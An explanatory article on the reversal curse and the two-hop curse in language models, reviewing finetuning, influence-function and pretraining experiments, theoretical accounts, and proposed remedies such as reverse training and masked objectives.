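# The reversal curse and the two-hop curse: what language models fail to infer from facts they have learned

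## What is the reversal curse, and which experiments showed it?

The reversal curse and the two-hop curse are two reported failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both concern facts that a model learned in training and can repeat on request. In the reversal curse, a model can complete "A is B" but cannot answer a question whose answer is "B is A". The two-hop curse involves two facts, one linking A to B and the other linking B to C. Researchers claimed in 2024 that a model could not get from A to C without writing out the middle step, but they have since largely revised that claim. The reversal curse, reported in 2023, has held up better, at least in the narrow form its discoverers described.

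### Background

Nearly every well-known language model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text more probable. The model stores what it retains from that text in its weights. The reversal curse concerns facts stored this way, rather than facts supplied in the prompt, which researchers describe as "in context."

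It is hard to know which facts were in a commercial model's training data, or how they were worded. Researchers get around this by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of their own documents. If the documents describe invented people, the facts cannot have been in the original training data.

Researchers commonly check what a model has learned from finetuning in two ways. The first is to ask it questions and compare its accuracy with chance, which is 3.3% when there are thirty possible names. The second is to measure the probability the model assigns to a continuation of a prompt, usually reported as a natural logarithm. A log-probability of -10 means about 1 in 22,000, and values closer to zero mean a more probable continuation. Because a model assigns some probability to every possible continuation, including those it would never output, this measure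 can detect an association too weak to show up in the model's answers.

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In the original reversal tests, models had to answer straight away.

### The claim

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Reversal Curse*. In their example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may well be able to say who Tereshkova was, but the sentence doesn't help it answer who the first woman in space was. More exactly, if the training text always gives a name *n* before a description *d*, the model is no more likely to produce *n* when given *d* than to produce a random name.

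The reversal curse is a claim about models trained on a fact in only one order. Chatbots name Tereshkova when someone asks about the first woman in space because the internet states that fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues used descriptions that fit only one individual, so the reversed statement follows from the original, whereas "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". They also had a statistical reason to expect models to do better. People vary the order of their sentences, so a text that states a fact in one order is more likely to state it in the other order too. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence.

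### Invented celebrities

In Experiment 1, their main test, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a name and a description. For instance, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They randomly split the name-description pairs into three sets of 30. The training documents put the name first in one set and the description first in another, while the third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included the third set because a model trained on both orders for 30 celebrities might learn the pattern and apply it to the other 60. They wrote each fact in 30 paraphrases per order, because the group's earlier work had found that paraphrases help models generalise. This produced 3,600 short documents.

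The researchers finetuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on these documents, then queried it about each fact in ten new wordings. They later repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-3 model, with 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly.

| Model and training set | Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reversed |
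|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights), 3,600 documents | name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights), 3,600 documents | description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 (350 million weights), 40,000 documents | name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 (350 million weights), 40,000 documents | description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The low scores for name-first facts in the trained order are partly an artefact of exact matching, which is much harder to satisfy with a long description than with a name. The zeros in the last column are below the 3.3% that blind guessing would achieve.

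A later replication suggests why. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities and also got near-zero accuracy on reversals. The finetuned model always chose names that had appeared as completions in training, regardless of the description. Names from the name-first set never came at the end of a training sentence, so the model never chose them. A score of zero can therefore reflect which names the model tends to output, and the model could in principle still have learned a weak link from description to name.

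Berglund and colleagues finetuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each. For each of the twelve resulting models, they compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. They ran two statistical tests per model, one for a difference in means and one for any difference in distribution, and none of the 24 p-values fell below 0.05. With only thirty facts, the tests could miss a slight increase in the right name's probability, but in eleven of the twelve models the right name was, on average, slightly less probable than the wrong one.

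The wrong names may have had an advantage if training had placed some of them at the end of sentences. A side experiment on Llama-7b, a model from Meta, avoids this problem by keeping the name fixed and varying the description. It used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed before the prompt. After training on 30 versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model gave her name no higher probability after her own description than after somebody else's. This result covers only one fact, but it supports the same conclusion.

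Accuracy in the reversed direction never rose above chance with any of the twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size tried on the smallest GPT-3, or the dozen tried on Llama-7b. Increasing model size from 350 million to 175 billion weights did not help either.

Experiment 3 replaced facts with instructions. Some training documents told the model how to answer a question, for example to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". Others put the answer first, telling the model to answer with "Charlotte's Web" when it saw that question. Each version had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer, so the model could learn how to use the instructions. On the other 100 pairs, Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it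 put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the correct answers in the answer-first version to chance. A model can sometimes guess correctly by picking an answer from training that suits the question.

The finetuning result has been easy to reproduce, and the Gemini repeat is one example. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports another, which used 100 randomly matched pairs of real-life names, presented as husbands and wives or as parents and children. Training only in the forward direction left reverse accuracy at zero.

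Lampinen and colleagues found a partial exception. They built a network of facts about made-up animals and objects, in which a statement and its reversal belonged to a larger, consistent structure. After ordinary finetuning on it, the model reversed facts somewhat better than chance, probably because other statements gave it another way to infer the answer. For example, if the training text mentions that eagles have wings, the model can more easily guess that eagles are birds, even if the text only ever says "birds include eagles". Berglund's celebrities come with no such helpful facts, so the model can only get the name by inverting the trained sentence. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) uses them as a strict test for this reason.

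### Real celebrities and their parents

The best-known illustration of the reversal curse comes from Experiment 2, which involved no finetuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son.

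This result comes from a 2023 model and is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiments, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. The researchers guessed that web pages rarely mention the parent before the celebrity, which is plausible, but they could not check. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. The prompt did not discourage this, since it told the model to answer "I don't know" when the answer was unknown and included an example.

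The scoring has its own oddities. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a success if any one answer was right. They had a decent reason: the prompt asked for any child, and GPT-4 might name a sibling of the celebrity. The rule favours the model, so if anything it makes the reverse score too high. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 28% instead of 33%.)

The choice of pairs, however, exaggerates the gap between the two directions. GPT-4 supplied the 1,573 pairs, so its forward score on them is 100% by construction, and the 79% and the 33% are percentages of different totals. Even a model that recalled facts equally unreliably in both directions would look worse in one direction if we kept only the pairs it happened to get right in the other.

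Berglund and colleagues addressed some of these objections by running the test on the Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. Privacy refusals cannot explain that gap, and neither can the ten-tries rule, because the researchers measured the probability of the right answer directly for these models. Selection is also less of a problem, since Llama was not used to choose the pairs. However, facts that GPT-4 recalls well in one direction are probably common in that direction on the web, which Llama also learned from. We also don't know how often each order occurred in the training data, so we cannot tell a failure to reverse a fact from a failure to learn one that rarely appears in the needed order. Only the finetuning experiments separate the two.

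No one appears to have published a repeat of the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact had direct questions, whose answer comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions, whose answer comes first. Without chain of thought, all but one of the models did worse on the reverse questions. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about nine points to two.

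That gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress because the tests used different facts. Facts from Wikipedia also appear widely on the web in both orders, so a model may answer a reverse question correctly without reversing anything. As in the celebrity test, there is also a selection effect, because the scores cover only facts that a model could supply when given the original passage up to the missing item, which tests the forward direction.

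Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They take this to mean that models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it, though the result may support a weaker conclusion.

 A multiple-choice question puts the right name in the prompt, and from there the model can run the fact in the order it learned.

### Evidence from other methods

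Two other groups found the same effect in 2023 using different methods. Evans (2026), the senior author of the Berglund paper, credits both as co-discoverers in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, used influence functions rather than finetuning. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given output. The group worked out how to compute these estimates for models with up to 52 billion weights. The texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name.

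To test this, the researchers wrote sentences about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. They estimated how much training on each sentence would affect the model's probability of completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with his name. Sentences that mentioned the office before Pfaff had high influence, even when heavily reworded. When Pfaff's name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the office from the sentence didn't change it. The remaining influence therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff", and the link between the man and the office contributed nothing.

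The same thing happened with translation. For an English sentence followed by its Mandarin version, training texts that ran from Mandarin to English typically had less than a tenth of the influence of the same texts in the other order. This extends the effect beyond sentences of the form "A is B", and to models that have only been through pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, whereas a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes over a whole training run.

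Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, filled that gap by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain day in Princeton, and tested them on the other half. This gave the models a better chance than Berglund's set-up did, because they practised the task directly on tens of thousands of people.

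Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even for the easiest question, which listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It didn't help to give each person five differently worded biographies, shuffle the sentences, or use larger models and a population of five million. Scores improved only when the biographies gave some of the attributes before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the training order. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Experiments on fairly small models can't support a claim that strong, but these do rule out the possibility that the reversal curse is only an effect of finetuning.

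Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Most human readers would do badly at this too. Allen-Zhu and Li offer the result only as an illustration, because they could not control what GPT-4 was trained on.

### Reversal in the prompt

All of these failures disappear when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked demonstrations and a statement about one of their invented celebrities, then asked for the reverse. Every size of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction.

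This test may be too easy, since the prompt held little besides the sentence to be reversed. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the whole training set into the prompt, so the model had to find the relevant celebrity among all the others before reversing the fact. Accuracy was nearly perfect, whereas finetuning on the same data had produced almost no correct reversals. Models can evidently infer that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt. The problem is in how they learn the fact during training or how they retrieve it afterward.

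## Why do models fail to reverse facts, and does changing the training fix it?

The usual explanation is that training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is", but doesn't make "Alice" more probable given "Bob", because the model never has to predict "Alice" from "Bob". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) made this argument soon after the original paper appeared.

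Berglund and colleagues had already sketched a similar account. A training update on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B too could help the model answer reverse questions later, but the update is "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A at that moment.

The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. It also equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B, so in principle the two directions constrain each other. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that next-token training fits only the first product, and nothing forces the model's other predictions to agree with it.

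### A toy example and a proof

Imagine a model that is just a table of scores, with a row for each name in the question and a column for each possible answer. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. All scores start at zero. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan", the table might look like this:

| Name in the question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
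|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the question is about Alice, the model gives Bob a probability of 98%, since *e*⁵ is about 148 and the other three names count for 1 each. When the question is about Bob, it gives every name 25%. (Real training would also push the scores of the wrong answers in the first two rows below zero.) More training on the same facts doesn't help, because each update changes only the row of the name the model is predicting from, and the model never predicts from Bob during training.

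In a real network, names share weights, so strengthening the link from Alice to Bob could in principle strengthen the link from Bob to Alice. Theorists have ruled this out for some very small models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) studied a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. If the weights start at zero, training drives the probability of the forward answer towards one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance. In experiments, the failure persisted with more layers and different vocabulary sizes.

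*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves a related result, Theorem 3.3, for a model whose table *W* is the product of two trainable matrices. Each name is a single token with its own coordinate, and the vector for "wife" is set to the negative of the vector for "husband". Attention is fixed to weight the name and the relation equally, so the answer scores are ½*W*(name) + ½*W*(relation).

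Many tables would fit the training facts. With small enough steps, training on such a product tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score every right answer above the others by a set margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low for tables with a simple, repetitive structure. If there are at least two pairs and only one table has the smallest norm, the theorem shows that after forward-only training, the table gives the right name for a reverse question exactly the same score as every other name on that side.

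A table for one couple, ignoring the relations, shows why. The forward fact requires a 1 in the Alice-to-Bob entry. If the Bob-to-Alice entry is *x* and the others are zero, the nuclear norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* is zero. Adding the uninformative statements "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob" puts a 1 in each of the two remaining entries. The norm is then about 2.24 if *x* is zero but only 2 if *x* is one, so the simplest table now includes the reverse fact.

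This is the identity bridge, the paper's proposed remedy. A second theorem shows that a model trained with it ranks the right name above all others. A one-layer model trained this way on ten pairs reversed all ten.

The method worked less well in a pretrained model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" to the hundred couples did not help the model reverse facts. The researchers had to rephrase the sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The model then answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, up from none. It also partly learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when one-token numbers served as names, but 10% when names were three tokens long.

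The paper describes this as breaking the curse without reversed training data, which is a little generous because the rephrased sentence comes close to stating the reverse fact. It trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about the wife of someone who is in fact Bob.

### Changing the data

A more direct remedy is to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). Reversing the word order turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model then struggles to produce the name in the right order. On invented facts, this method gave 95.8% reverse accuracy for two-word names but 2% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact gave 100% for both lengths. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the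 segments also gave 100% for both, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

With random segments, a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model went from 0% to 99% at naming invented celebrities from their descriptions. In the other direction, from name to description, it went from 4% to 70%. (The scoring was more lenient than Berglund's, accepting the right answer anywhere in the first 64 tokens.)

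The gains were much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used the method in pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on half of that text, presented both forwards and reversed. Given a parent, the standard model named the celebrity child 0.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model 3.6%. On general benchmarks, the standard model averaged 49.4%, the random-segment version 48.8%, and a model trained only forwards on that half of the text 47.5%. Reversed text therefore does little harm, and may help when data is scarcer than computing power.

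On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, reverse training raised a model's accuracy at naming a person from zero to 99% when it was given all six attributes, but accuracy stayed near zero when it was given only the birth date. In the reversed biographies the name comes after all the attributes, and the model seems to link it to the whole set rather than to each one. Reversal can also teach a model false relations, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed the order of names without marking the text as reversed, their model made this kind of mistake 44% of the time. Marking the reversed text brought the rate to zero.

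Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write extra training data. They prompted it to list what follows from each training sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second version, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for inferences that link one document to the others. After finetuning on the enlarged set, reversal accuracy on Berglund's celebrities was close to 100%. The method relies on models' ability to reverse a statement in the prompt, and has them do so before training. It requires extra computation, and the model has to write out the useful inferences in advance.

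### Hiding words anywhere in the sentence

Masked training changes the prediction task rather than the text. It hides some words anywhere in a passage and trains the model to recover them from the words on both sides. Given "A is B", the model may have to predict B from A or A from B.

The share of tokens hidden in masked training affects how well a model learns facts in both directions. BERT, Google's masked model from 2018, hides a fixed 15%. Kitouni and colleagues compared training methods on a simple task of matching invented keys to values. Masking at a fixed rate gave about 21% accuracy in both directions, while drawing the rate at random for each example gave 100% in both. Next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. A fixed rate may work poorly because a long name can have more tokens than are ever hidden at once, so part of the answer is always visible in training.

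On real Wikipedia text, random-rate masking had only a small advantage over next-token training on reverse questions. Models with 100 million weights answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly after masking and 4.3% after next-token training. The masked model did worse on forward questions, answering 11% correctly compared with 14%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next word, and the models took much longer to learn it.

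Masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting from a fully hidden passage and filling it in step by step, use this kind of training. They are less prone to the reversal curse, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that masking is only part of the explanation. Masking turns "A is B" into "*blank* is B", which trains the model to recover A from a B on its right. It doesn't train the model to answer a reverse question, "B is *blank*", where B is on the left.

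Jeon and colleagues work out their explanation for a one-layer model, where B's contribution to the score for A is the product α × *Y*. *Y* is an entry in a table like the one above and measures how strongly B points to A, while the attention weight α measures how much the blank draws on B. In most current models, a token's position affects attention but not the content that attention retrieves, so *Y* is the same whether B is on the left or the right. Training on "*blank* is B" raises *Y*, which also helps the model answer the reverse question as long as the blank still attends to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that updating this shared entry reduces the error on the reverse question. They also prove that attention in the two arrangements tends to rise and fall together, under a statistical assumption they have not established for practical models.

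After forward-only training, one-layer diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions, depending on sequence length, and autoregressive models answered none. The best evidence for the theory comes from changing how the model encodes position, where three encodings ranked in the order the theory predicts. On ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the content; 43.1% with the most widely used encoding, which keeps the two separate; and 99.8% with one that also makes attention scores in the two directions differ only by a constant.

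The large diffusion model LLaDA showed the same signs. As researchers finetuned it on parent-child facts in one order, the probability of the right answer in the other order rose steadily, but stayed below the probability in the trained order. The theory does not explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or when reversing a statement would be a mistake.

### One fact or two?

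These methods could work by giving the model a single representation of a fact that works in both directions, or by teaching it the reverse as a second fact. To look for evidence of which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with two alternatives. One was a BERT-style masked model. The other was a method from Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, which brings masking to autoregressive models. The model is given a copy of the fact with some words hidden and trained to write out the full version.

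Many facts in each dataset appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that they were reversible. The test used facts that appeared in only one order.

| Dataset | Next-token training | Masked model | Autoregressive model with masking | Masking, but first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
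| Berglund's celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret because the methods used different pretrained models, BERT-Large and Google's Gemma-3 4B, on the last two datasets. The last column is more informative. The researchers never hid the first-named item, so the model was never trained to predict it from the second. The model still saw both items together and was trained to recover the rest of the sentence, but it could not reverse any of the facts.

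In the converse experiment, the second item was never hidden during training. The masked model could not produce it even in the original forward order, so having a word in the input is evidently not enough for a model to learn to produce it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the networks. They recorded the activity in the inner layers at the point of answering, for 20 facts and their reverses, and measured how far apart the patterns were. The two directions of a fact were far apart with both masking methods. (The paper contradicts itself on which method groups facts about the same item more closely.)

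Even if the patterns for a fact and its reverse are far apart, a consistent operation could still connect them, such as adding the same vector each time. To check, the researchers took the difference between the two patterns and trained a linear classifier to distinguish it from the difference between the patterns for that fact and some other fact. For the autoregressive model with masking, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same item. This suggests that the models store the two directions as separate entries. But a linear classifier can detect only simple relationships, and the researchers acknowledge that a nonlinear mapping could still connect the two directions.

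After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than an association between the two words.

Separate entries are compatible with the shared storage in Jeon and colleagues' theory. In the theory, "*blank* is B" and "B is *blank*" share an entry because both require predicting A from B, while predicting B from A uses a different entry. Both papers suggest that masked training works by filling in the second entry, which next-token training leaves empty.

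### What the failure means

Berglund and colleagues offered two readings of their result, the bolder of which is that training fails at basic logic. One objection is that the same models make this inference when the fact is in the prompt. Another is that models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true, so a model may have drawn a conclusion that it doesn't state. Berglund and colleagues concede the second objection and call the logical reading a simplification.

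Their more careful claim is that models fail to learn that facts stated in one order tend to appear in the other order too. One objection is that seeing a fact thousands of times in one order, and never in the other, may be good evidence that people don't say it the other way round. That could explain why a model gives the reversed sentence as a whole a low probability, but not why the right name is no more probable than a random one once the question has given the description. The results of Coda-Forno and colleagues also count against the objection. Their invented-symbol dataset gave all but 200 of its 20,000 facts in both orders, yet next-token training still failed on those 200.

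Others found the result unsurprising. They argue that a link from A to B and a link from B to A are separate entries in a lookup table, so training a model to fill in one won't fill in the other. In their view, a model can learn both if it is trained on both, or with an objective that predicts in every direction. Defenders of the original paper reply that this misses what made the result interesting, which is that learning one direction doesn't produce the other. The experiments partly support both sides. Reverse accuracy collapses when training never requires the reverse prediction, so the fixes work largely by adding that missing training. But masked models can learn the reverse without training on the sentence in reverse order, and they can answer questions in an arrangement they weren't trained on, so they do generalise to some extent.

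It is also unclear whether the curse marks a difference from human learning. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have long found that recalling a list in reverse is harder. Some studies suggest the two directions use different mechanisms. For example, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affects backward recall but not forward recall. People may also find it easier to recall the name of Tom Cruise's mother from his name than to recall his name from hers. But the recall studies mostly concern memorised sequences rather than facts, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in models.

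Everyday use hides the problem for well-known facts because the web usually states them in both orders, but Golovneva and colleagues note that many other facts appear rarely or only once, and therefore in only one order. A model may recall even a famous text in only one direction. In March 2024, GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, but it gave the wrong line when asked which one comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave".

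## Can a model combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps?

Reversing a fact involves a single link, but a question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" involves two. The model has to work out who Russ married and then where that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unnamed spouse the bridge entity. A model can use chain of thought to name the spouse before recalling the birthplace; otherwise it has to do both steps inside the network, which is known as latent reasoning.

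In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported that models cannot combine facts learned from separate documents without writing out the steps. They named the failure after the reversal curse and suggested that it, too, might be a fundamental limitation of language models. According to a later notice on the paper, recent research contradicted key claims. The researchers then revised the paper and gave it a new title without the word "curse"; the latest version dates from November 2025. The revision keeps the original experiment, in which models fail completely, but adds another in which they sometimes succeed. The researchers now conclude that models are capable of latent two-hop reasoning, though whether they succeed depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

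### Russ, Hay and Showing

The researchers invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers wanted words that are single tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. They finetuned models on questions and answers about these people, always putting the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents.

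For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the reasoning written out. These examples gave the model a chance to learn how to combine facts in general. The other 243 triplets appeared in training only as single facts, and their two-hop questions were used for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the training set had 68,580 examples.

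As in the reversal experiments, the people were invented, so the model could not rely on shortcuts such as having seen the first and last items together. It could beat chance only by combining the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

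As with reversal, a model might have learned a link too weak to change its answers. The researchers checked for this in Llama and Qwen by measuring the probability the models gave to the right answer. Throughout training, it was almost the same as the probability they gave to an answer taken at random from another test question. The result was the same when the researchers left the two-hop examples out of the training data or kept only those with direct answers, although either change made the models worse at chain of thought.

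An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had better results. In *Taken out of context* (2023), some finetuning documents described how fictitious chatbots behave, for example by responding in German. Others stated which company had released which chatbot, such as "Latent released Pangolin". The researchers then prompted GPT-3 to respond as "Latent's AI assistant", without naming the chatbot. Scores were low overall, but with one prompt GPT-3 responded in German to most of the test inputs. So models may not always fail to combine two facts, even when both are invented.

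### Two attempted repairs

A transformer passes its input through layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about Russ's spouse, it has to retrieve the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If the birthplace is stored in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the model identifies Hay too late to look up where Hay was born.

Balesni and colleagues argued that bad ordering could not be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one place. This argument assumes that the model stores marriages and birthplaces in layers independently of each other. If finetuning tended to put both in the same few layers, the order could be wrong much more often.

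To put the facts in the right order, the researchers therefore trained Llama on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the two-hop examples while updating every layer. They ran this sequence twice so that the model would not forget the earlier stages. The right answers to the held-out questions became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at chain of thought, so the test did not perfectly isolate the effect of the order.

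For the second repair, the researchers added a training penalty meant to make the network represent the bridge entity internally. They applied it in layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers, at the point where the model has just processed the words that describe the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". In one version, the penalty was high unless the internal state there predicted the token "Hay". In the other, the penalty was high unless the state resembled the vector that represents "Hay" when the name appears in the input.

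On the training questions, the penalty fell to zero, so the model had learned to produce the right bridge entity for each one. On the held-out questions, the bridge entity was detectable at barely above chance, and accuracy did not improve. The model had apparently memorised a name for each training question instead of learning a general way to look up a spouse. The researchers also acknowledge that the penalty rewarded the model only for identifying Hay, not for using Hay to find the city.

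### When the facts appear together

Models did better when both facts were in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama then answered some of the held-out questions without writing out the steps. The marriage always came before the birthplace, because the reversal curse would otherwise keep the model from learning to predict Showing from Russ.

However, this may not be reasoning. The researchers point out that if Showing regularly follows Russ in a document, the model can learn to associate the two and skip Hay. They tried separating the two facts with other text. A few sentences about the couple's height and love of climbing made little difference, but accuracy fell when the document also covered three other couples, and fell to chance with ten others. Even then, the model gave the right answers a higher probability than random ones.

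When the researchers presented the revision on an online forum, one commenter suggested comparing these scores with the score from guessing among all the cities in the document. One of the researchers agreed that they should have done this, and was sympathetic to the view that the same-document result isn't true reasoning. The commenter then repeated the test with three other couples in the document and got about 25% on one run, compared with roughly 5% in the paper. This made the commenter more confident that the model was reasoning, but a model that remembered the document and picked one of its four cities at random would also score 25%.

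Balesni and colleagues also gave Llama the facts in the prompt, without finetuning, shuffled among the facts of ten other triplets. Llama again answered some questions correctly without chain of thought. This task is easier because the model can attend to both sentences directly and doesn't have to retrieve anything about Russ or Hay from its weights. Small models still don't do it reliably. When Allen-Zhu pretrained a series of models for a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, began to show latent two-hop reasoning about birth years, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of its advantage over guessing.

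### One invented fact and one real one

The strongest evidence against a general two-hop curse comes from tests that combine an invented fact with a natural one, meaning a real-world fact the model learned in pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this idea in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, which appeared within weeks of the original two-hop paper. They finetuned an open model, OLMo-7b, on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".

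To score the model, Feng and colleagues ranked the candidate answers by probability and counted the wrong ones above the right one. The average was about nine before finetuning and zero afterwards. In a second dataset, the invented fact supplied the second step. The model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The average on this dataset fell from 9.5 to 1.8. New facts could evidently serve as either step, though the effect appeared only at certain learning rates, and ranking a short list of candidates is easier than answering freely.

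The researchers also froze the first 24 of the model's 32 layers during finetuning. The model still learned the new facts perfectly but could hardly use them as the first step. Freezing the last eight layers had the same effect on the second step. Ordinary finetuning seems to store a fact in both early and late layers, which makes it less likely that Llama failed with Russ and Hay because the two facts were stored in the wrong order of layers.

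Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to combine facts during pretraining, when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the "dax" facts before their consequences, or along with them, could later infer the consequences of new "dax" facts. Models trained on all the consequences first did much worse.

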